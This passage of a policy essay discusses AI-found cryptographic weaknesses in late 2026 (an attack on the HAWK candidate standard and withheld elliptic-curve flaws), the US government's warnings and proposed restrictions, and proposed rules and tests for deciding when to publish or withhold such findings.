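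The standards were harder to change than HAWK. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM, so replacing it would take years. Ryan advised organisations not to make immediate changes, because hurried ones could introduce mistakes that put their data at greater risk than the attack does. Publication was useful here mainly as an early warning that gave standards bodies time to examine alternatives while the attack was still impractical.

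### A starting point for a practical attack

Publishing a theoretical attack can help someone build a practical one. Van Gent and Pulles published an approach to attacking HAWK that did not work at the time, and an AI model later supplied the missing step. This did no harm because HAWK was still a candidate for standardization. If millions of phones had been using it, their paper would have given an attacker most of what they needed.

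According to CIRG, researchers have also used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to develop slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. OpenAI released the refutation in late October, and the attacks followed about a month later. The gains are theoretical, but they show how quickly others can apply a general result to cryptography.

Anthropic's algorithm could improve in the same way. In the illustrative formula above, the number 20 makes the new attack much slower than the old one at a degree of 256. If someone reduced it to 2, both attacks would take the same number of steps, and at 1 the new attack would take only 2⁶⁴. Aaronson warned that researchers often improve such constants. Anthropic says it tested its method and concluded that the attack could not become a practical threat, but its failure to improve the attack is limited evidence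 that a stronger model or a specialist would also fail.

Secrecy would have delayed this work, but also the search for replacements, which is likely to take longer. Other laboratories were already using AI to study mathematics, and the structure of these lattices was an obvious place to look. An attacker would need both a much better algorithm and a large quantum computer. Standards bodies can use the time before either arrives if they know the problem exists.

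Publishing a later improvement that broke ML-KEM with an ordinary computer would be riskier, because attackers could use it at once and users would have no replacement ready. Whoever found it could not justify releasing the details just because Anthropic had safely published the theory. Even announcing that it existed would be dangerous, because other researchers would already know from Anthropic's papers where to begin.

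## The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

In October 2026, Scott Aaronson reported that AI companies were testing whether their internal models could break important cryptographic protocols. In November, he predicted that AI laboratories had cryptographic results they had not disclosed, and in the first week of December the US government and two of the companies confirmed it. The results concern cryptography that people already use, so the companies had more reason for caution than Anthropic had with HAWK, a scheme that had no users.

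### Two warnings on December 2

The government issued two texts on December 2 that differed in tone. In its notice, the NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency as saying that these discoveries and quantum computing together present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

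The second text was a joint statement from the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Much of the rest is praise for American leadership in AI and the government's partnership with industry.

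The two texts don't contradict each other. The NSA's "significant threat" includes quantum computers, although some news reports, such as AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026), attributed it to the AI discoveries alone. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so the agencies may still expect a narrow threat now or a wider one later. The joint statement was also written for everyone, including people who might panic, while the NSA was writing for operators of military networks, who have secrets to protect for decades. Those operators faced a January 1 deadline under the NSA's existing rules, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

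Some people did panic, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). But Google and Mozilla also sped up their moves to stronger encryption, so the warning prompted some defenders to act even though it named no scheme.

Experts disagreed about how alarmed to be. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". In an interview for *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan,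 2026), he described that week's scare as only the start. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

In a short statement on December 3, NIST, which sets the civilian standards, told organisations to accelerate their migration aggressively and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older schemes. But NIST named no algorithm, and Soghoian points out that its stated confidence in the post-quantum standards seemed to concern only Anthropic's published lattice research.

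The British government then supported the American account. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the NSA, so it is unclear how much the NCSC had checked independently before he made the statement.

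### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that researchers testing their unreleased models had found the weaknesses behind the government's warning. The several facts they disclosed about the weaknesses are all useful to people protecting systems, and most also save an attacker some work.

| What the companies disclosed | How it helps defenders | How it narrows an attacker's search |
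|---|---|---|
| Some of the cryptography that protects the internet has weaknesses, which researchers found while testing AI models | Organisations have a reason to start replacing older schemes | There is something to find, and a capable model can probably help |
| The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed | Nobody should wait for a software patch | Looking for coding errors in particular programs won't lead to them |
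| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | Organisations know what to move to | The attacker can ignore those standards and study the schemes they replace |
| The weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers | Engineers can judge the two pieces of news separately | The lattice papers are a poor place to start |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | Organisations have time to test replacements | The attacker should not expect quick results |
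| Both companies aim to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027 | Others can see how urgently informed companies are acting | The attacker learns roughly how long those companies may remain exposed |

Defenders most needed the third fact, that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. If the companies had announced only that some encryption was weak, organisations would not have known whether the new standards were any safer, and many might have stopped migrating to wait for news. However, ruling out those standards also left attackers with only a short list of encryption schemes to examine.

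The first fact is probably the most useful to a rival laboratory. A manager who doubts that a model can find a new weakness in a long-studied scheme may refuse to pay for the attempt, but it is easier to justify once two companies have announced success. The companies could hardly have kept this secret, since any explanation for the government's warning would have revealed it.

The companies withheld the name of the affected scheme, their methods and the exact timelines of their discoveries. They also didn't estimate how much computing an attack would require, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

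Withholding the methods slows an attacker the most, because someone who knows which scheme to study might still fail to find the weakness. The reason for withholding the timelines is less obvious. Exact dates might help a rival work out which model made the discovery and how long it took. They would also let outsiders check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

### How reports came to name elliptic curves

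The affected scheme soon became public. With its December 2 notice, the NSA had published technical guidance telling operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. It suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that could not yet move to post-quantum schemes. Matishak and Martin caution that the guidance does not describe any of the listed methods as broken, and that the NSA had not approved them for national security systems anyway.

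People outside the government still drew conclusions from it. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog that a reliable source had told him P-256, a common curve of that size, was broken, and noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected.

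On December 7, the *New York Times* reported that AI models had identified a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). The newspaper's unnamed sources said the weakness affected only a "weaker version" of the technique. *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (EconoTimes, 2026) stresses that the finding does not establish a breach of Bitcoin, bank transactions or communications systems.

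Unconfirmed reports are more useful to attackers than to defenders. An attacker who acts on a false report wastes some computing time, but a bank may spend millions replacing the wrong equipment first. Bank managers also can't tell from the phrase "weaker version" whether their bank uses that version. Once the name had leaked, the companies protected much less by staying silent on this point than they had a week earlier, although confirmation would still have removed an attacker's remaining doubt.

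The newspaper's sources also said that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI reproduced much of the result, which implies that it didn't reproduce all of it. The companies instead wrote in their joint statement that their researchers "separately found weaknesses". Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI reached the same result a month later through its own work, or if each company also found something the other did not. But a laboratory that replicates a result usually knows about it beforehand.

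Whether OpenAI's researchers had a hint affects how long the secret is likely to last. If they found the weakness without one, within about a month of Anthropic, other laboratories with similar models may well find it too. If they knew which scheme to study or what Anthropic had achieved, their success is weaker evidence that a laboratory without that knowledge could do the same. Since December 7, however, newspaper reports have given every laboratory at least a hint.

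### The research pause and the proposed clearances

A developer can withhold a discovery and continue the research that produced it, but according to two unnamed sources in the Reuters report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October. Google's nearly stopped in November, the same month Mark Chen reportedly gave his instruction at OpenAI.

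The news site Axios attributed the request to the Trump administration as a whole. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios excerpt reporting that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The NSA told the *New York Times* that it was not "slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the laboratories on defence and research.

The pause may not be complete. Anthropic released its lattice papers on November 30, so it could evidently still publish finished work. The joint statement also uses the present tense to describe testing models' cryptographic abilities before release. The companies may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing those tests, but the statement doesn't mention a pause.

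The NSA is considering further restrictions, according to the same Reuters sources:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Customers of commercial AI models would have less ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The agency has shared these proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. According to Reuters, requiring clearances would be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. It would also be stricter than the 1981 review, which was voluntary.

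Security clearances are normal for employees of private companies that do secret government work, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. US AI companies employ many foreign experts, and would have to seek exemptions for them or move the research to American staff. One Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. A rule meant to keep results from foreign governments could therefore exclude some of the people best able to assess those results.

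A first look would also renew the conflict of interest the NSA had in Admiral Inman's time, because the agency could use a weakness while other people's systems stayed exposed. Soghoian argues that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which is supposed to settle such conflicts, favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

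He also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, disclosing them earlier could have spared organisations a rushed and expensive migration. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is slight evidence that it didn't, though the NSA would not necessarily tell even a close partner about everything it can break.

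### Reasons to withhold the details

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web browsing, messages, banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, no vendor could repair them quickly. If a weakness is serious and its discoverers publish the method, an attacker who understands the method no longer needs an unreleased model to find the weakness.

Even imperfect secrecy is worth something when replacement is slow, because a delay gives people time to leave the affected scheme. To illustrate, suppose organisations replace it on a steady 2% of the original systems each month. If an attacker gets a working method after three months, 94% of the systems will still be exposed, compared with 76% after a year and 28% after three years.

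Most defenders also don't need the method, because their remedy is to replace the older schemes with post-quantum ones, whatever the details of the attack. The withheld weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, whereas the lattice papers concerned the mathematics behind those standards.

The companies can also publish an attack later, but they could not withdraw it after publishing it. However, that reason alone would justify withholding almost anything, as Crootof noted about GPT-2.

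### Rediscovery and the limits of secrecy

The main argument against secrecy is that other people may find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this when they note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. One Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese open-weight models to make such discoveries six to nine months later, and Mowshowitz guesses about a year.

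If Anthropic's model found the weakness in October 2026, a rival model 90 days behind would reach the same level in January 2027. A model six to nine months behind would reach it between April and July, and one a year behind would reach it in October. Anthropic and OpenAI could finish protecting their own systems before October 2027, but most other organisations could not. The estimates of these lags describe models' general progress, so they don't show that anyone would look for this weakness or find it. Still, none of them gives a reason to expect the secret to last until most organisations have replaced the scheme.

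Rediscovery is a stronger argument against a pause in research. Carter argues that if American laboratories stop looking, adversaries will find the weaknesses first and won't warn anyone. Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz points out that governments can restrict mathematics and have done so for decades. But he thinks a pause on code-breaking would gain only a few months to a year or two, because AI models will keep getting better at mathematics in general. If the laboratories then resumed the work, they might find many weaknesses in quick succession.

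Mowshowitz accepts that nobody can steal an attack the laboratories never found, but notes that they put far more effort into building models than into breaking codes. Anyone who stole a capable model's weights could use the model to look for attacks, so the pause protects less than it seems to unless the weights are secure too.

Outsiders also can't check what the companies found, so they have to rely on assurances from the government and the companies that the weaknesses are real, the threat isn't immediate and the new standards are unaffected. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke publicly. The joint statement mentions no outside review like the one that cryptographers gave the lattice papers. An error would do less harm here than in most cases, because organisations need post-quantum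 cryptography anyway, but it could lead them to replace the wrong systems first.

People who know about the weaknesses can protect themselves before others do. The details seem to be known mainly to two companies and the US government, although the NSA briefed the NCSC, and Cloudflare received a briefing on something it couldn't fully describe. A hospital or a small foreign bank has to decide what to replace first without knowing what these organisations know. An ordinary bug creates the same problem, but usually for only a few months.

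Vague warnings can make the repair more dangerous. Soghoian fears a rushed repeat of the worldwide upgrade before 2000, when programmers had years to plan and test repairs to software that stored years as two digits. Engineers who replace encryption in a hurry can cut off important services by mistake. Other organisations may do nothing. In the earlier illustration, suppose the lack of detail slowed replacement from 2% of systems a month to 1%. A year of secrecy would then protect only as many systems as six months at the faster pace. Naming the affected scheme while keeping the method private might therefore protect more people, particularly now that newspapers have named the scheme.

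### Goldwasser on research and Altman on government

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the case for withholding dangerous details but opposes slowing the research. She supports closer coordination between AI laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She considers responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems.

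She argues against slowing research because confidence in a scheme depends on repeated attempts to break it. Those attempts have worked well because researchers could publish and criticise one another's results. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. If legitimate researchers slow down, their adversaries can still make similar discoveries. She hopes AI will also help researchers prove lower limits on the effort needed to break a scheme, which would give users a better reason for confidence than a history of failed attacks.

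Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, which her article discloses. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on data while it stays encrypted. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest. In practice, though, her distinction between discovery and disclosure works only if a laboratory that continues research on attacks can keep the results secure for years, since someone could leak or steal them.

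Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly paused their research at the government's request when their joint statement cited Goldwasser's warning about slowing research. Reuters saw a hint of behind-the-scenes tension in the statement. The companies may have wanted to show that they disagreed with the pause without openly criticising the agency that asked for it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more accommodating on a podcast released on December 6. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and thought the government was right to decide how it was done and "who sees what when". He expected the government to set the rules, which he said would require "a new level of closeness" with the companies (Ingham, 2026, *Altman says US government will set rules for AI cryptography work*). He knew of no impending crisis but expected the move to new cryptography to be hard.

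The government does have advantages in making this decision. It can compare a discovery with secret intelligence about what other countries can do, and it can set the same rule for every company so that a cautious one doesn't fall behind its competitors. Axios described the NSA as the only federal agency with the technical staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. But a company that leaves the decision to the NSA is relying on an agency that may benefit from the weakness. Altman's view would be easier to accept if a court, Congress or another agency could review the NSA's decision.

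Altman also gave a reason why a long pause would be harmful. He noted that developers of new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and that those attacks may work against older algorithms too. A rule against finding attacks would therefore delay the design of replacements. His point supports Goldwasser's case for continuing the research, although he used it to explain why the government would have strong opinions about where and how companies did it.

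### Why a 90-day deadline does not fit

Neither company has given the date of its report to the government. If Anthropic reported the weakness in October 2026, a 90-day deadline would fall between December 30, 2026, and January 29, 2027.

No large organisation could replace its public-key cryptography in that time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI will have some systems exposed for five or six months after the deadline if they finish migrating at the end of June 2027, though they plan to have the most critical systems ready earlier.

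The official timetable is much longer. American and British authorities aim to upgrade to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). A presidential order from June 2026 requires the US government's most important systems to change how they establish encryption keys by December 31, 2030, and how they sign data by December 31, 2031, as Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports. Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest.

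Replacing key establishment first makes sense because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later. But someone who learns to forge signatures in 2031 can't go back and send a fake software update in 2027. The White House budget office (OMB) memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells civilian agencies to plan the migration and prioritize critical technology. It does not apply to national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules.

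If the finders had to publish 90 days after October 2026, attackers would have the method for about four years before the end of 2030, while organisations were still replacing the scheme. Anthropic's policy for software flaws already allows a different timetable when the fix is a change to a technical standard.

A deadline works on a software vendor because the vendor can meet it by working faster. No single organisation can do that here. Threatening to publish would put some pressure on all the scheme's users, but the slowest would put everyone they communicate with at risk.

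The companies have not published any other limit in its place. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but have announced neither a date for releasing the details nor a condition, such as a share of systems that must migrate first. The 2031 target is for replacing encryption, and nobody has promised to publish the weaknesses then. Some people will still be using equipment with the old schemes after that, so the companies and the government could always cite their exposure as a reason to wait longer.

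## Rules for deciding what to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date or condition for publishing the weaknesses they withheld in December 2026. A rule written in advance could have required them to give one. Since the argument over GPT-2, researchers have proposed several rules for publishing risky AI research. Most of these proposals dealt with models and academic papers, so they need some adjustment to fit flaws in other people's systems.

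### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations, two for researchers, two for the leaders of research groups, and two for conferences and journals. The Partnership, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, wrote them after two years of workshops and consultations.

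- Researchers should report what each paper contributes and why they did the work, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power it took. The last figure helps others estimate what an attacker would need to repeat it.
- Researchers should also discuss consequences with colleagues throughout a project, for example in seminars.
- Leaders should review the likely consequences early, while a team can still change its plans.
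- Leaders should praise people who point out risks, so that nobody fears losing funding or a publication for doing so.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how carefully authors have considered the consequences, much as they judge how well authors discuss earlier work.
- A separate panel with a wider range of expertise should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands. The panel should look for a safer version, for instance by removing some details or giving the code only to vetted people.

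The last two tasks are separate because authors would leave out the worst risks if they expected a frank list to prevent publication.

The Partnership expects authors to consider consequences more thoroughly when their paper contributes more. This rule suits papers about models but works badly for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's matrix multiplication result was a major advance but gave attackers almost nothing. A browser bug may expose millions of people even if it adds nothing to science. The Partnership recognises that a small advance can occasionally do great harm, and leaves such cases to the separate panel.

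Some institutions already did this. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and in March 2021 it announced a checklist for authors. Both came before the Partnership's recommendations, so they show that the ideas were practical but not that anyone followed its advice. Srikumar, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, still wanted organisations to experiment with different kinds of review and study their effects.

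### Lessons from other dangerous research

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviews how biologists, security researchers and nuclear scientists handle dangerous information and adapts some of their methods for AI companies. In 2011, a US advisory board asked scientists to remove key methods from a paper on making bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers paused such experiments for a year, and the journal *Science* eventually published the paper. In another case, the discoverers of a new botulinum toxin left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but shared it with colleagues who were developing an antitoxin.

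Wasil and colleagues' first proposal for AI companies is a review board with at least one member each from the safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would send it papers and planned model releases. Its members would read the abstract, let harmless work through, and recommend full, partial or no publication for the rest. Each company would decide whether the recommendations are binding.

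A board was expected to examine only three to ten decisions in full, partly because OpenAI had listed 18 publications for 2022. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers in one day. A board member who spent ten minutes on each abstract would need 15 working days to decide which papers to read.

The second proposal is a questionnaire for researchers to complete before a major release. They would imagine that the release had caused a catastrophe and explain how it might have happened. They would also consider how much the work would help careless competitors, and whether a limited release would provide most of the benefits. Finally, they would state what they propose to release, to whom, when, how and why.

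Under the third proposal, "responsive release", researchers write up a risky finding and store it in an encrypted archive that records the date, along with their reasons for withholding it. They publish when another team publishes something similar, and may publish anyway after a set time. The recorded date lets them claim some credit for the discovery. Robert Hooke similarly published his law of springs as an anagram in the 17th century.

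Responsive release suits a training method that might speed up a race between companies, but it suits a vulnerability less well because the other team's publication would expose users before anyone had warned them. The finder of a vulnerability has to immediately tell the people who can repair it.

Parts of these proposals were already in use. DeepMind had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, though Wasil and colleagues wanted it to focus more on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's public ledger of hashes now provides a dated record of software flaws, much like the record in responsive release. But Wasil and colleagues do not name any company that had adopted all three proposals.

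### Malik and ul Haq's decision matrix

In *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of Generative AI*, Malik and ul Haq (2025) propose a matrix that leads to one of three decisions. They start from the view that researchers should normally disclose what they find, but may delay when disclosure would do serious harm. The delay should be proportionate to the danger and end as defences improve.

| Criterion | Favours full release | Favours staged or controlled release | Favours delay |
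|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of misuse | Minor harm | Targeted harm, such as fraud | Widespread or catastrophic harm |
| Ease of misuse | Needs an expert or large resources | Needs moderate skill or access | Anyone could do it |
| Defences | Ready to use | In development | None known |
| Public benefit of openness | High | Moderate | Low |

The matrix works well when all four answers fall in the same column. For the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December, the answers would probably fall in several columns. A practical attack could do widespread harm, which favours delay, but it would probably require an expert, which favours release. A replacement exists, but most organisations have not yet installed it. Malik and ul Haq give no rule for combining mixed answers, and recommend that a committee of ethicists, security professionals and other experts use the matrix.

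They test the matrix on GPT-2, on models that write exploits and on Meta's Llama 2. For GPT-2 they recommend a staged release, which is what OpenAI did. OpenAI released the full model after almost nine months and did not give better defences as a reason, although they write that the release came after six months, once detection had improved.

Malik and ul Haq also want independent review boards, a central channel for reporting dangerous model behaviour, and government review of the most capable models before open release. Journals would require a statement of risks with each model. A company that delayed a release would have to explain why, what it was doing about the danger, and what would end the delay. Malik and ul Haq do not report any organisation using their matrix.

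### Five tests for a finding

These proposals, Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, and the existing rules for software flaws together give five tests for separating a general method from a vulnerability. No single source lists all five.

1. Does the finding name a target that people use? This follows from the definition of a vulnerability used by CISA and its partners. On its page about publication norms, the Partnership on AI adds that coordinated disclosure depends on having someone to notify, which is difficult when the weakness is, say, people's tendency to believe a realistic video.
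2. How much work remains before the finding becomes an attack? Shevlane and Dafoe call this "sufficiency", and Malik and ul Haq's criterion of how easily people could misuse a model is similar.
3. Can anyone fix the target, and how soon? Shevlane and Dafoe consider both whether a fix exists and what it costs to spread. Disclosure deadlines for software rest on the same question.
4. Is independent discovery likely? Shevlane and Dafoe ask this about attackers, and the Partnership on AI asks how soon another research group would make the discovery.
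5. Do defenders need the details? This comes from Shevlane and Dafoe's factors for defenders and from the question about limited release in Wasil and colleagues' form.

The first test settles most cases. A finding that names no target in use is normally a general method, and the developer should publish it. If the finding does name a target, the second test determines whether publication would really help attackers. The third and fourth determine how long secrecy is useful, and the fifth what the developer can release in the meantime.

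Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with the Partnership on AI about the fourth test, because they would ignore the chance that other researchers will publish the same result. A developer can meet their objection by using the test only to decide how long to withhold something. If a repair takes three months and rediscovery probably takes a year, secrecy would protect nearly everyone. If the repair takes five years and rediscovery still takes one, secrecy alone would leave most users unprotected, so the developer has to warn them early.

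Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case outside computing that shows why the third test matters. In 2003 Matthew Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. By his own account, the only complete fix was to replace the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze was following the habits of computer security, where a vendor can often send everyone a patch, but each building's owner would have had to pay for new locks.

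### The tests applied to seven items

| Item | Target in use? | Work left for an attacker | Repair | Independent discovery | Do defenders need the details? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | No | Choose a harmful task and train a model | Nothing to repair | Likely | Yes, to study and improve models | Publish |
| Matrix multiplication algorithm | No | Find a scheme that it weakens enough to break | Designers can increase key sizes if necessary | Likely | Yes, to recalculate safety margins | Publish |
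| Weights of a coding model | None named | Run the model and look for flaws | Maintainers can fix only the flaws they know about | Depends on rival models | Many want the model itself | Test it, then usually publish |
| System specialised in finding bugs | None named, but it can find many | Little | A separate patch for each flaw | Likely as general models improve | Yes, maintainers need to use it | Give maintainers access first |
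| Unpatched bug | Yes | Often little | Usually weeks or months | Fairly likely | The vendor does, while most users need only the patch | Withhold until a patch or deadline |
| Attack on a candidate standard | No users yet | Varies, but there is nobody to attack | Designers can change or withdraw it | Likely | Yes, to choose a sound standard | Publish after short notice |
| Attack on deployed cryptography | Yes | Varies greatly | Years | Uncertain | Most need only the scheme's name and a replacement | Warn users and withhold the method, unless the attack is far from practical |

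The weights of a coding model are hard to classify because the tests apply to findings, and a model is a capability. The weights don't identify a target, but users can ask the model to find one. Developers also can't judge a model by what they intended to build. According to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, without any training aimed at security.

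Before publishing a coding model's weights, a developer has to measure how cheaply the model can find serious new flaws in software. It could switch off the model's refusals, have it search current versions of widely used programs, and calculate the average cost of each such flaw it finds. Suppose the new model needs $2,000 of computing per flaw and the best model already available for download needs $2,500. Publishing the weights would then add little to what attackers can already do. If the older model needs $50,000, many more attackers could afford the search after publication, and the developer should treat its coding model as a system for finding bugs.

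A specialised bug-finding system may be little more than a general model with good instructions, some testing tools and a program that discards false alarms. Its developer can publish the test scores and a general account of how it works while limiting who may run it. AI Central reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 12 partner organisations and about 40 other groups responsible for critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Maintainers who couldn't afford to run the model needed the credits to benefit from early access.

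The right length for that head start is harder to determine. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners had reported by November 2026, so a head start of a few weeks would leave most of them unpatched. The developer could list the programs and kinds of flaw it will wait for, and set a latest publication date based on when it expects others to publish a similar model.

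The tests support Anthropic's decision to publish its attack on HAWK in full, because HAWK was a candidate standard that nobody relied on yet and NIST could still choose another scheme. They would not support it if companies had already installed HAWK, or if the attack also worked on a deployed scheme with similar mathematics. A reviewer should check for both before publishing an attack on a candidate standard.

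Whether to publish an attack on deployed cryptography depends heavily on how much computation the attack still needs. Anthropic's lattice attack concerned schemes that people already use, but it needed more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so publishing it was reasonable. An attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ would be a much harder case. The million fast machines in the earlier illustration would take about 35,000 years to carry it out, but one further discovery that saved a factor of a million would cut that to 12 days. The symmetry in HAWK saved far more than that. A developer should therefore allow for future improvements when it decides whether an attack is practical.

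### A sample clause

A company could turn these tests into a short clause in its publication policy:

> We publish our research results by default. If we keep one private for commercial reasons, we do not describe the reason as security. We may withhold details for security only if they would give real help to someone attacking a system or scheme that people use, and its users need time to repair or replace it. The head of security makes each decision within 14 days and records the target, the likely attack and the expected repair. Two outside experts with no financial interest in the company review the decision within 30 days. If they object, the board of directors decides and records its reasons. We give the withheld details privately to those who can make the repair, and publish the rest. Each decision expires after 90 days, or after one year if the repair requires a new standard. The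 head of security may renew it only after another outside review. If someone else publishes the details, we reconsider within a week.

The clause makes publication the default, so anyone who wants to withhold a result has to justify it. This prevents a reviewer's caution from becoming the company's policy. Reviewers usually face worse consequences for approving a harmful paper than for blocking a harmless one, and the Partnership on AI warns that organisations may hold back safe work for this reason.

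The exception is too narrow to justify banning whole subjects. Paragraph 2 would let OpenAI's researchers work on the problems Mark Chen reportedly told them to avoid, and would restrict only the details that help an attacker. It would not have allowed anyone to withhold the RSA paper in 1977, because the paper named no system to attack.

Naming a decision-maker makes it clear who is responsible, even when a committee is involved. In 1978 the NSA's director blamed middle managers for the secrecy order against George Davida. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in December that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but did not say who in either company made the final decision.

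Outside review keeps the company from being the only judge of its own case. It also adds people who could leak the secret, though a small panel adds little risk. Wasil and colleagues suppose that each employee has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. If ten people know it, the chance of a leak is about 5%, and two reviewers would raise it to about 6%. With 100 people, the chance is 39%. (Wasil and colleagues give 60%, which is the chance that nobody leaks it.) Limiting how many employees see the details is therefore more important than excluding two reviewers.

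A company can publish part of its work and leave out the rest, as the botulinum researchers did when they withheld only the sequence. It may still withhold the wrong details. The Partnership on AI imagines a case in which a company publishes the parts it thinks are safe and a student uses them to work out the rest. The outside experts should therefore try to reconstruct the missing details before the company publishes.

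The expiry date prevents a temporary delay from becoming permanent through neglect. For cryptography, it forces a new decision each year without requiring publication while most users are still exposed. The head of security could renew the secrecy several times, but would have to show each time how far the replacement had progressed.

The clause depends on researchers noticing a dangerous result before they publish it. OpenAI's staff missed an important theorem in their own November paper, and an author could overlook an attack in the same way. Quickly checking each paper's main results against known attacks would catch the obvious cases. Praising people who raise concerns, as the Partnership on AI advises, would help catch others.

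### Security as a pretext

The Partnership on AI concedes that outsiders have difficulty telling a real security concern from a company's wish to protect its technology. In 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" (quoted by Wasil and colleagues), and readers could not tell how much each reason mattered.

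Under the sample clause, OpenAI could not have cited security as a reason to withhold GPT-4's size, since knowing a model's size does not help anyone attack a particular system. It could still have kept the size secret, but it would have had to say the reason was commercial, which is less respectable than security.

A determined company could still get around this rule by claiming that a profitable algorithm threatens some cryptographic scheme and choosing reviewers who seldom object. Someone else should therefore choose at least one of the reviewers. The 1981 cryptography study group proposed a similar split for its review panel. The company should also report each year how many results it has withheld for security, for how long, and how many it has since published. If it withheld 40 results and published only one of them over the next three years, outsiders would have good reason to doubt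 its explanations.

### Clues in the decision to withhold

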